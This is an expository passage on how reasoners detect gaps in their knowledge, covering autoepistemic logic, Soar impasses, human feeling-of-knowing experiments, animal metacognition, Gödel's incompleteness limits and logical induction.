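People sometimes treat their own lack of information as evidence. The computer scientist Robert Moore made this kind of inference precise. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, models how an ideally rational agent would reason about its own beliefs, in what he calls autoepistemic logic. His example is his belief that he has no older brother. Moore didn't get this belief from a parent telling him so, or from piecing together other evidence. He reasons as follows:

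1. If I had an older brother, I would know about it.
2. I don't know of any older brother.
3. So I don't have one.

Moore writes LP for "I believe that P", which is true exactly when P is among the agent's beliefs. If P is "I have an older brother", then "If I had an older brother, I would believe that I did" becomes P → LP, and "I don't believe that I have an older brother" becomes ¬LP. The conclusion, ¬P, follows by ordinary logic.

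Moore distinguishes this from default reasoning, in which people draw plausible conclusions from inconclusive evidence. If he believed that most MIT graduates were eldest sons, he could conclude that he was probably one too, since he went to MIT. That conclusion might be false even if his evidence was correct, but if both premises about the brother are true, he can't have one.

Still, he would withdraw the conclusion if he found a birth certificate for an older brother. In ordinary deduction, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Moore explains the difference by comparing "I don't believe that P" with "I am hungry", which can be true at noon and false an hour later. The second premise was true of his old beliefs but is false of his new ones, which include the brother. The discovery also shows that the first premise had been false, because he had a brother and didn't know it.

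The closed-world assumption and Clark's rule work the same way. If someone adds "Ann is Dee's parent" to the record, the program stops returning "no", which it returned only because it found no proof. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because adding facts can remove conclusions.

Moore's first premise also provides a statement of what is covered, which the family record lacked. Suppose the owners are sure that they have listed all of Bob's parents, but not all of Dee's. They could add the rule "if someone is Bob's parent, this file implies it" but no such rule for Dee. When asked whether Dee is Bob's parent, the program could then correctly conclude that she isn't. When asked whether Ann is Dee's parent, it would leave the question open. Under the closed-world assumption, the program would treat the file as complete on every subject.

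How hard it is to establish the second premise depends on what counts as a belief. If an agent's beliefs are just a list, a lookup can show that P isn't on it. But Moore's ideal agent is logically omniscient, so it lacks the belief that P only if P can't be derived. Moore acknowledges that no real agent is like this. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* presents a program that solves the brother problem in real time, using a form of introspection and special treatment of what "now" means while the program is still reasoning.

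### How Soar detects that it is stuck

The agents considered so far look for gaps when someone asks them a question. A Soar agent detects them while deciding what to do next. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, divide each decision into two phases. First, every rule that matches the current situation fires, which may trigger more rules, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. Then a fixed decision procedure examines the preferences that the rules have produced, such as that one operator is better than another, and tries to make a choice. If it can't, there is an impasse. The 1986 version distinguishes four kinds:

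| Impasse | When it happens | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several options remain and nothing ranks them | A preference for one of them, or a finding that the choice doesn't matter |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other, for instance by ranking A above B and B above A | A further preference that settles the matter |
| No-change | The procedure finds nothing to change, often because no rule carries out the chosen operator | Usually, a way of carrying out the operator |
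| Rejection | The rules reject the current option and no others are left | A new acceptable option |

The current Soar manual treats rejection of every option as a kind of no-change impasse. It also adds a type of impasse for contradictory requirements, such as rules that both require and prohibit the same operator.

*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) illustrates a tie with a baseball pitcher called Joe Rookie. Joe is facing a left-handed batter, and his rules propose both a curve ball and a fast ball. If another rule preferred the curve ball, he would throw it without further thought. Without that rule, the two proposals tie, and Soar opens a substate, also called a subgoal, to resolve the tie.

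In the subgoal, Joe tries to remember how each pitch has worked before. He brings in details of the current situation one by one, until the left-handed batter and the windy weather remind him of a game in which a fast ball led to a home run. He therefore prefers the curve ball. Soar saves the result as a new rule to prefer the curve ball when it is windy, the batter is left-handed and both pitches are options. The rule leaves out details that played no part in the decision, so it also applies to other left-handed batters.

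When Soar creates a subgoal, it records what kind of impasse occurred, which decision was affected, and which options were tied. This record specifies an open question, and Soar's rules use it to select the next step, so it is the kind of represented gap that the necessity claim requires.

The procedure that detects a lack of knowledge has no information about baseball and doesn't deliberate. It only checks whether the preferences determine a choice. It can also distinguish a lack of knowledge from knowledge that a choice doesn't matter. If the rules rate two options as equally good, it picks one at random and there is no impasse.

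Soar isn't a counterexample to the exclusivity claim, because it reasons. But it does undermine the third step of the argument, because a fixed check produces the representation of the gap before deliberate reasoning begins. A defender of the claim could reply that firing the rules that come before the check already counts as reasoning in the minimal sense.

One can test this reply by imagining a Soar agent with no rules. Nothing proposes an operator, so the agent reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal. Nothing proposes an operator there either, so it reaches another impasse, and so on. Laird and colleagues warn that an agent without enough knowledge can fall into this kind of endless series. The agent would record one lack after another without deriving anything. These records would hardly be represented gaps, because the agent could use them only to create more subgoals. But if it had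 a single rule that sent each record to a person and asked for help, it would have a use for the records and still not be working anything out. Such an agent comes close to a counterexample to the exclusivity claim, although a defender could insist that following even one rule is reasoning.

An impasse is also an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* notes that one can occur just because an action takes a long time in the outside world, and the agent then usually only has to wait. Conversely, a bad rule that always preferred the fast ball would prevent the impasse and hide Joe's ignorance, as a wrong entry does in the family record.

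An impasse also does not show that the agent lacks the answer altogether. The tie showed only that the rules that fired immediately had not settled which pitch to throw, and Joe could work that out from a memory he already had. Only a failed search through everything he could remember and infer would have shown that he had a derivation gap, and even then a signal from the catcher could have filled it.

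### A narrower claim

A lookup is enough to establish a storage gap, where an entry is missing from the store, because it checks the place where the entry would be. The claim that only a system that reasons can register what is missing is therefore too strong. However, a lookup can't establish a derivation gap, where the store does not imply a statement. That gap exists only if the statement has no proof of any length, so the system has to rule out every possible proof, either by trying them all or by reasoning about what the store could imply.

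A system can do this work in advance. The forward-chaining program, for example, adds the one new fact that follows from the family record. There are 24 possible statements that one of the four people is another's parent or grandparent. When the program finishes, the file contains three of them, and the other 21 are open. A failed lookup then shows that a statement doesn't follow from the record, but only because the program has already completed the search.

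If someone then adds that Cal is Dee's parent, it follows that Bob, who is Cal's parent, is Dee's grandparent. Until the program runs again, a lookup will find no entry for this fact and will wrongly suggest that it can't be derived.

The narrower claim is about *establishing* a gap, because anyone can write one down. The clerk who stamped Dee's card could add "grandparents cannot be worked out from this file" without checking. But after the new entry about Cal, the stamp would be wrong, and someone would have to search the file again to find that out.

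## How people and animals know that they do not know

Someone has to search a file to establish that it doesn't imply a statement. People often seem to skip such a search when they judge what they don't know. Most can say that they don't know the population of Ulaanbaatar almost as soon as they hear the question, without going through what they know about Mongolia. People can reason, so they can't be a counterexample to the exclusivity claim. But psychologists can test whether people find gaps in their knowledge *by* reasoning, which bears on the idea behind the claim, that nothing else could reveal those gaps.

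### Fast and slow "don't know"

In 1981 the psychologists Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people arrive at "don't know" in two ways. In their account, quoted by Ackerman (2026) in *It's Time to Opt Out*, people first search memory for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they quickly say "don't know". If they find something, they examine it in detail, and if it doesn't contain the answer, they say "don't know" more slowly.

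This implies, oddly, that readers should be slower to say "don't know" about something a story told them was unknown than about something it never mentioned. Suppose a story says that nobody knew what was in Maria's suitcase, and doesn't mention what she ate for breakfast. When someone asks about the suitcase, readers remember the sentence about it and have to examine it before they answer. A question about breakfast brings nothing to mind, so they can answer immediately.

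*Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) reports six experiments using narratives, timed questions and a recognition task. In certain conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when a narrative gave no information than when it explicitly stated that something was unknown. When they had no information, their response speed was related to how familiar the question was.

Like the clerk's stamp on Dee's card, an explicit "nobody knew" is a gap that someone has already put into words and stored. Readers sometimes took longer to use this record than to react to finding nothing, so their fast answers probably came from a gap signal rather than a stored description.

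### Retrieve or calculate?

A quick signal is especially useful when there is another way to get the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, such as 23 × 27, and repeated them until people had learned some of the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had to choose whether to recall the answer or compute it. Their choice depended on their feeling of knowing, the sense that they could recall the answer.

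In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), participants had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to retrieve or compute an answer, which was meant to be too short for them to retrieve it first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they had chosen to retrieve, and 20 seconds if they had chosen to compute. Correct retrievals that met both deadlines earned by far the most points.

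Participants usually chose well. But Reder and Ritter also included problems that combined familiar numbers with a different operation, such as 23 × 27 after practice on 23 + 27. Participants didn't know the answers to these, yet were just as likely to think they did as with the original problems. How often they had seen the parts of a problem was a better predictor of their feeling of knowing than whether they knew its answer.

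Participants may have mistaken the trick problem for the original and begun to remember the original's answer. To test this, Schunn and colleagues included some problems that participants saw often but rarely answered. On five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen, so participants had little chance to learn any answer.

Participants knew the answers to these problems only about 10% of the time, compared with 26% for the normal problems, but the more often they saw one, the more likely they were to choose to retrieve its answer. Once the researchers controlled for how long participants had spent on a problem, the kind of problem made no difference. So the feeling seems to come from the question, and people can have it without having begun to remember any answer.

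The signal was fast and useful, but far from perfect. On multiplication problems, participants took about 0.65 seconds to choose whether to compute the answer or retrieve it from memory. They answered correctly 90% of the time when they chose to compute, but only 68% when they chose to retrieve.

Schunn and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which memory is a network. Each problem has a node that connects its numbers and operation to its answer. The node's lasting strength depends on past exposures to the problem:

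B = c Σ tᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here B is the strength, tᵢ is the time since the i-th exposure, and c and d are positive constants. If d is 0.5, an exposure four minutes ago adds half as much as one a minute ago. Nothing in the formula refers to the answer, so a problem can seem known because its node is strong, even if the link to the answer is weak or missing. In the model, activation also reaches the problem's node before the answer, so the check can finish before retrieval, which may be why it might be worth checking first.

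To judge whether they know an answer, people apparently check whether they recognize the question, whereas a function that saves its past answers checks whether it has the answer.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found something similar with pairs of words. In two experiments, generating the second word of a pair, rather than reading it, improved participants' later recall but did not affect their feeling of knowing. Seeing the first word beforehand, in a task where they rated how pleasant words were, raised their feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. In a further experiment with general knowledge questions, however, exposure to either the question or the answer raised the feeling, so familiarity with the question is not always the only influence.

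Familiarity can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues (2013) had students rate some Polish nouns for pleasantness to make them familiar. The students then studied pairs of nouns, half of which began with a rated word. When tested, they saw the first word of each pair and either picked its partner from three options or said "don't know". In the first three experiments, they said "don't know" for 24%, 33% and 29% of the pairs with a familiar first word, and for 30%, 37% and 35% of the others. The effect is modest, but earlier studies had found that such familiarity doesn't help people recognize the right answer, so Hanczakowski and colleagues call it an "illusion of knowledge".

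### What comes to mind during a search

People can have a feeling of knowing something even after failing to remember it, as when a name is on the tip of their tongue. Their judgments about whether they will recognize the answer later are better than chance but far from perfect. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that directly detects whether an item is in memory. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this monitor to a computer's file directory, which shows whether a file exists without anyone opening it.

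Koriat argues that people cannot directly sense whether an answer is stored in their memory. In his accessibility model, they can judge this only from what comes to mind when they search for the answer, such as fragments of a word, related facts or details of the context. Their feeling of knowing is stronger when more information comes to mind and when it comes more easily and vividly. Incorrect information can also strengthen the feeling, because people often have no independent way to tell that it is incorrect.

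The two views differ about someone who tries to name the tiny principality between France and Spain and comes up with "Liechtenstein". If she had an internal monitor, it could still detect that "Andorra" was in her memory. According to Koriat, her feeling of knowing is based only on what her search turns up, so if the search misleads her, the feeling will too. He presents three experiments as evidence against the internal monitor.

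He also criticizes how researchers had tested such feelings. They typically moved on if a participant correctly answered "Andorra", but asked about the feeling of knowing if the participant wrongly answered "Liechtenstein". This revealed the mistake to participants, who might not have noticed it themselves. It also left out correct answers, even though people have to judge those too.

This dispute matters for the exclusivity claim. If people had a directory of what they have stored, they could detect a gap by checking it. If Koriat is right, they have to estimate what is in their memory from incomplete and sometimes misleading clues. He sums up the basic idea as "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." He describes the estimate as an inference, which may be conscious or unconscious, so it could count as reasoning in the minimal sense. But it needn't involve thinking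 about what the answer could be or what would follow from it.

Koriat's model could be compatible with the evidence about familiar questions if each describes a different stage. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early on, and that what comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question was familiar enough to make people search further. This resembles Glucksberg and McCloskey's account, in which people examine what they remember only if a preliminary search finds something relevant.

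### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't say "I don't know", but researchers can give them a way to avoid a question. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and later tested whether they could pick it out from a set. On some trials, they could decline the test and get a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which also describes a related test on an arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays and that they declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, they still performed well on the tests they took.

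*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), a review, reports that later experiments confirmed the pattern. Monkeys also tended to decline if the experimenters hadn't shown them a picture to remember. This suggests they were responding to whether they had a memory, not just to how long they had waited.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that monkeys make flexible decisions but deny that this requires any awareness of their own ignorance. A monkey in Hampton's experiment knows it has to touch the picture it saw earlier. Taking the test looks like a good way to get the better food if the monkey still has the picture in mind, and declining looks better if it doesn't. To choose well, the monkey has to respond differently depending on whether it has a memory, but it doesn't have to represent itself as having or lacking one. Carruthers and Williams argue that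 responding differently in this way is just part of having a memory.

They similarly explain why monkeys look before they choose when they haven't seen which of two places contains food. The absence of information triggers a state whose content is a question, such as where the food is. Like the child who wonders where the cat is, the monkey needn't think about its own lack of knowledge.

Some of the evidence comes from tasks in which animals can skip a difficult choice between things they can see. Capuchin monkeys at first made poor use of this option, which some researchers took to mean that they couldn't monitor their own uncertainty. But the task had only two answers, so a guess was right half the time. When researchers used six answers, cutting the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%, the capuchins began to skip difficult choices. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the capuchins were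 responding to risk.

Carruthers and Williams also cite a 2019 study in which adults with and without autism did a skipping task modeled on the ones for monkeys and rated their confidence in a separate task. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping, but worse at judging their confidence. This would be surprising if both tasks depended on the same awareness of uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams admit that there might be two separate kinds of self-monitoring, but see little reason to think so.

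Hampton (2019) describes monkeys as "sometimes metacognitive", meaning that they sometimes monitor their own thinking, and argues that some of this monitoring appears to rely on introspection. Proust (2019) questions a common objection to such claims, that knowing what one knows requires concepts like knowledge and belief.

Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, notes that children often guess when asked what is inside a box, and that until they are between four and six they can't say whether they guessed or knew. Their reports don't show whether they are unaware of their ignorance or only have trouble with words like "know" and "guess".

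The main disagreement is over whether having a gap signal that guides behavior is enough to represent the gap. On either view, the monkeys don't refute the exclusivity claim, because they can reason in the minimal sense. But if Carruthers and Williams are right, the monkeys seem to count against the necessity claim, because they weigh the likely results of taking and declining a test without representing the memory they lack.

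### Treating a blank as evidence

People can think about the limits of their knowledge. Koriat (1995) gives the example of someone who judges whether they could know an answer by reflecting that they know very little about South Africa. Such reflection can also lead to a conclusion about the world. Moore, for example, infers that he has no older brother from the fact that he doesn't believe he has one.

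Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure that he hadn't, because it was "not something that one would forget". He could have concluded much less from not remembering a handshake with a junior diplomat. Gentner and Collins expected such inferences to be stronger when the event was more memorable and when the person knew more about the subject.

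They tested this with 14 students and ten short scenarios. In one, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but doesn't remember seeing a robin. Students rated how likely it was that she had seen one, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). They also rated a version that mentioned the other birds but said nothing about her failure to remember a robin. Other versions replaced the robin with a wren, which is less memorable, or varied whether the niece was an expert or a novice.

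Across the scenarios, students gave an average rating of 1.26 when they weren't told that someone had failed to remember, and −0.78 when they were. The average was −1.46 if the person who couldn't remember was an expert, but close to neutral, at −0.10, if the person was a novice. The failure lowered the rating from 2.39 to −0.97 for memorable things, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for less memorable ones.

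Probability theory supports this pattern. Let p be the probability that something happened, before considering memory, and let r be the probability that the person would remember it if it had. Assuming that people don't remember things that never happened, the probability after finding no memory of it is:

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose p, the probability that an event happened before considering memory, is 50%. If r, the probability of remembering the event if it happened, is 95%, as it might be for shaking hands with a president, having no memory of it lowers the probability that it happened to about 5%. If r is only 20%, the probability falls just to 44%. Someone who overestimates their memory will therefore be too confident that the event didn't happen. If they believe r is 95% but it is really 50%, they will think the probability is 5% when it should be 33%.

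So people need some idea of r, but it isn't clear where they get it. In a second experiment, with 14 other students, Gentner and Collins found evidence against the idea that people judge their expertise by how many similar things they can remember. If they did, failing to remember an elephant at the zoo should lower the rating more for someone who remembers five other animals than for someone who remembers two. Instead, the failure lowered the average rating by 1.32 with two other items (from 1.66 to 0.34) and by 0.63 with five (from 1.81 to 1.18).

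This is evidence against the simple idea that people judge their expertise by counting what they remember, but it doesn't show how they do judge it. Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer list may have drawn attention to what the person had probably seen and away from what they knew. They also point out that the students were judging other people's memories, and that more direct tests might give different results.

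Frosch, Beaman and McCloy (2007), in *A little learning is a dangerous thing*, asked participants to judge people's relative wealth from their names. Participants used whether they recognized a name as a clue, and they judged more accurately when they didn't recognize some of the names than when they recognized all of them. The clue works because the names people hear most often tend to belong to richer people. Not recognizing a name can therefore help people judge wealth, even when they know nothing specific about the name's owner.

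### When people give up

People who can't recall an answer may still be able to work it out, as Reder and Ritter's participants often did. If they can't work it out, they need a way to decide when to stop trying. In some standard theories, people keep thinking until they reach a target level of confidence. According to Ackerman, this implies that they would never stop if they couldn't reach that level, as may happen with a hard problem.

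Ackerman's model has three rules for stopping. People submit an answer once they are confident enough in it, and the confidence they require falls as time passes. They also limit how long they will spend. The third rule, which is new, is that they opt out if their confidence is below a certain level. Three experiments with 596 participants in total used both problems and general knowledge questions. How often people opted out varied with the task, the incentives and the individual. But their confidence when they opted out remained stable, regardless of how long they had been thinking or whether the option was labeled "don't know", "skip" or "help".

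This suggests that running out of time isn't the only reason people give up. But people can have low confidence even when an answer follows from what they know. In one of Ackerman's earlier studies, people had to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three others, as "cheese" does with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Someone who knows all three phrases can still fail to think of "cheese" and opt out.

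People also tend to opt out too rarely. On those word problems, participants opted out about 25% of the time, although only 55% of the answers they submitted were right. On a test of misleading math and logic problems, they opted out only 7% of the time, while getting about 35% right. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They are often confident even when they are wrong, so nothing prompts them to check.

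Quick signals can therefore reveal storage gaps, but people can miss a gap when the question is familiar, and unfamiliar wording may make them give up on something they know. People can also treat a storage gap as evidence that something is false or did not happen, provided they are right that they would have remembered it. Neither quick signals nor this kind of inference is enough to establish a derivation gap. Someone who immediately thinks of "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem gets no signal of a gap, even though the question contains everything they need to find the right answer.

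## What no reasoner can establish about its own gaps

People who answer "10 cents" could catch the mistake by adding up the two prices. But mathematical logic shows that no reasoner, however powerful, can know exactly what it lacks, at least if it derives all its answers from a fixed set of axioms.

### A search that may never end

In logic, a theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is the theory that follows from the standard axioms for whole numbers. A program can check whether a text is a correct proof from these axioms, so it can find every provable statement by going through all possible texts in order of length. If a statement has no proof, the program searches forever without ever establishing that none exists.

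Suppose some other program could list all the unprovable statements. We could run it alongside the search for proofs and learn whether any given statement is provable by waiting for it to appear in one list or the other.

No such sorter can exist for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. If a program finishes, such a theory can verify its output by working through its steps. Using a technique from a 1931 paper by the logician Kurt Gödel, one can construct a statement S that is equivalent, within the theory, to "the sorter labels S unprovable". There are two possibilities:

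1. The sorter labels S unprovable. The theory can verify this, and so it proves S. The label is wrong.
2. The sorter labels S provable. The theory can verify this too, and so it proves that S is false. If the label is right, the theory also proves S, and contradicts itself.

So if the theory is consistent, the sorter gets S wrong. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a closely related result, that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually finish.

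We can still recognize many unprovable statements. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, so if it is consistent, it doesn't also prove that 2 + 2 is 5. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### Proving that something is unprovable

Let □p mean "the theory proves p", so that □ plays the role that K played for knowledge. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent theory proves everything. If a theory leaves even one statement unproved, it must therefore be consistent. This means that a theory that proves ¬□p for even one p can prove its own consistency. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the relevant kind can do that.

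The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the conditions for the theorem:

- **Consistency:** the theory does not prove a contradiction.
- **Mechanical axioms:** there is a set of axioms for the theory such that a program can check whether any given statement is one of them.
- **Enough arithmetic:** the theory can represent statements and proofs as numbers and reason about them. Peano arithmetic can do this. A much weaker theory called Q has enough arithmetic to rule out a sorter, but not for the usual proof of the second theorem.
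- **A well-behaved □:** if the theory proves p, it also proves □p. It proves that whenever □(p → q) and □p are true, so is □q. And it proves that □p implies □□p.

The proof uses a statement G that is equivalent, within the theory, to ¬□G:

1. Suppose the theory proves G. Then it also proves □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it proves that too, and is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore doesn't prove G.
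2. The conditions on □ let the theory carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, then ¬□G", which is equivalent to "if this theory is consistent, then G".
3. If the theory also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G. By step 1, it would then be inconsistent.

The limit on proving ¬□p follows in a few more steps. Since a contradiction implies p, the theory proves that if it proves a contradiction, it also proves p. By contraposition, it proves that if it doesn't prove p, it is consistent. So if it proved ¬□p, it would prove its own consistency.

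*Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) applies this to the whole of mathematics. If mathematics is consistent, it can't prove that 2 + 2 is 5, but it also can't prove that no such proof exists.

Negative introspection failed for the overconfident investor because he had a false belief. In a theory of this kind, it fails for every statement the theory doesn't prove, even if the theory has no errors. Positive introspection always holds, because whenever the theory proves a statement, it also proves that it proves that statement.

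Whether 2 + 2 is 5 isn't a derivation gap, because the theory proves that the answer is no. To establish such a gap, the theory would have to prove both that it doesn't prove p and that it doesn't prove ¬p, but it can't prove either. If all its theorems are true, it also can't prove that a question it leaves open is settled. It is therefore ignorant of its own ignorance, and the same argument applies at every higher level. Fine's "black hole" is then the only kind of ignorance such a theory can have.

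A theory can still represent its gaps and reason about them. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, then it does not prove 2 + 2 = 5. Peano arithmetic would therefore be a counterexample to the necessity claim if that claim required a reasoner to establish its gaps rather than just represent them.

The second theorem is about formal proof, which is always relative to a particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. The theorem doesn't rule out other good reasons to think that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory can also prove that it is consistent.

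### Ways round the limit

A reasoner can avoid these limits by reasoning about a simpler subject. In the family record, forward chaining adds one fact and then stops, leaving 21 of the 24 possible statements about parents and grandparents unproved.

The record doesn't rule out any of these 21 either. The two stored facts and the rule would all be true even if everyone in the family were everyone's parent and grandparent, including their own. So all 21 are derivation gaps, and the program that checks the record can establish each one.

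This works for any record with a fixed list of names and relations, if its rules only add statements about them. There are finitely many such statements, and each pass either adds a new one or ends the search. It even works for the rule about relatives that made the simple program loop, because forward chaining stops when there is nothing new to add.

However, such a system can't express very much. In 1929 the mathematician Mojżesz Presburger showed that a program can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. But without multiplication, there is no general way to say that a number is prime.

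A second way around this limit is to consider only proofs up to a fixed length. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it never proves a contradiction, but it can prove that no proof of a contradiction has 100 symbols or fewer. The proof consists of checking every text up to that length. This works for any other fixed length, but Peano arithmetic can't prove the statement for all lengths at once.

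This kind of checking soon becomes impractical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Finding that a statement has no proof of up to 100 symbols also doesn't rule out a proof of 101.

The third option is to use a stronger theory to judge a weaker one. Mathematicians can formalize most of their subject in a theory of sets called ZFC. Suppose we add an axiom that ZFC is consistent, and call the result ZFC⁺. ZFC⁺ proves that ZFC does not prove that 2 + 2 is 5. ZFC cannot prove this about itself if it is consistent. But ZFC⁺ can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. We could add another axiom to get ZFC⁺⁺, and so on, but the same limit applies to each new theory. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that it also applies to the theory that combines the whole infinite sequence.

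Stronger theories also require more trust, since an axiom asserting that ZFC is consistent is unlikely to reassure people who doubt it. Assuming that what ZFC⁺ proves is true, it still cannot find all of ZFC's gaps. If it proved every true statement of the form "ZFC does not prove p", we could list them by searching through its proofs, and could then sort all statements by whether ZFC proves them, which is impossible.

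In a 1951 lecture, Gödel applied his second incompleteness theorem to people. He argued that people contradict themselves if they say they perceive with mathematical certainty that certain axioms are correct, and also say that these axioms contain all of mathematics. If they perceive that the axioms are correct, they must also perceive that the axioms are consistent, and this doesn't follow from the axioms.

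### Estimates and calibration

All three approaches try to establish gaps with certainty. A reasoner that can accept being temporarily wrong has more options. For example, a program could start by labeling every statement "unprovable" and change a statement's label to "provable" when it finds a proof. Each statement would eventually get the right label and keep it. This doesn't contradict the proof that there is no sorter, because nobody could tell which of the "unprovable" labels were final.

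These labels aren't much use because they don't show which unproved statements are likely to have proofs. Giving each statement a probability would be better, but standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1, which is the problem of logical omniscience again.

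A limited reasoner's probabilities can still be judged by how well calibrated they are. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 10% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 10% are true, and the same holds for other probabilities. Researchers use this standard for people and for language models. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 10% to each of 1,000 statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", for digits that it hasn't had time to compute. It is well calibrated if 97 of them turn out to be true, but not if 400 do.

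Good calibration doesn't show that a reasoner knows much. The reasoner in this example can't tell which digits are 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that a reasoner can cheat. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 statements, of which only 60 are true. It could then assign 80% to each of another 100 statements that it knows to be true. In total, 160 of the 200 statements are true, which is 80%, but its estimates for the first 100 are no better than before.

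### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way to assign probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improve them over time. They imagine a market in which a share in a statement is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and releases them day by day.

Traders in this market are programs that buy and sell based on past and present prices. Their running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

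Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $5. After that, every share it buys for 50 cents is immediately worth $1, so its profits grow without limit. These prices therefore don't form a logical inductor.

Traders can also improve prices without any idea whether a statement is true. If shares in p and in ¬p together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy one of each and make 10 cents, whichever is true.

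The main result is that for any process that announces theorems, some program computes prices that form a logical inductor. Each day, the program combines the strategies of a growing set of traders, each with a limited budget, and finds prices at which the combination makes almost no profit.

If a program can quickly write down a series of provable statements, the inductor eventually learns to give the nth statement a probability close to 100% by day n, even if the statement's proof will take far longer to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7, until it can compute the digit. In slides also titled *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant,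 Critch and colleagues give an example in which the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 is 10% after a minute of thought, 1% after a day and 0% in the limit.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run, with some qualifications. The result covers any series of statements that a program can write down quickly, each of which the theory eventually proves or refutes. If the inductor rates infinitely many of these at about 80% when their turn comes, and the share of those that are true settles to some value, that value is about 80%. A stronger result rules out the kind of cheating described above. Where such shares settle, no efficient rule can pick out statements that the inductor consistently rates too high or too low.

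The share of true statements doesn't always settle down. Suppose that statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that a very late digit of π determines whether the statements in each block are all true or all false. The best estimate for each block is a probability of 50%. But when a block ends, it makes up about 90% of the statements so far. The share of true statements is then either at least 90% or at most 10%, which makes the 50% estimates look very inaccurate.

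### What the market reveals about gaps

Calibration only makes sense for statements whose truth is eventually revealed. If the theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price still converges, but to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The price of a provable statement approaches $1, and that of a refutable one approaches $0. So in the long run, the prices show exactly which gaps are derivation gaps.

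But nobody can know in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute a deadline for each statement and each margin, such as one cent, after which the price of a provable statement would always be within that margin of $1. We could then watch a statement's price while also searching for a proof. If the price was below $1 by more than the margin after a deadline, we would know that no proof existed. Every unprovable statement would fail this test for some small enough margin, because its price settles below $1. We would then have a sorter, and since no sorter can exist, no program can compute these deadlines.

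Gödel's limit also has a counterpart in logical inductors. One based on Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. However, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor does learn to trust it for proofs up to any length one can compute. For example, by day n it becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction has 2ⁿ symbols or fewer. The inductor does more than trust every theory until someone finds a contradiction, because if a program can quickly write down a series of inconsistent theories, it also learns to distrust them, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

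A logical inductor can recognize its own uncertainty. If its probability for a statement is about 50%, it can learn to be nearly certain that this probability is between 40% and 60%. This is a useful substitute for negative introspection, although it concerns the inductor's current probabilities, not what it could eventually prove.

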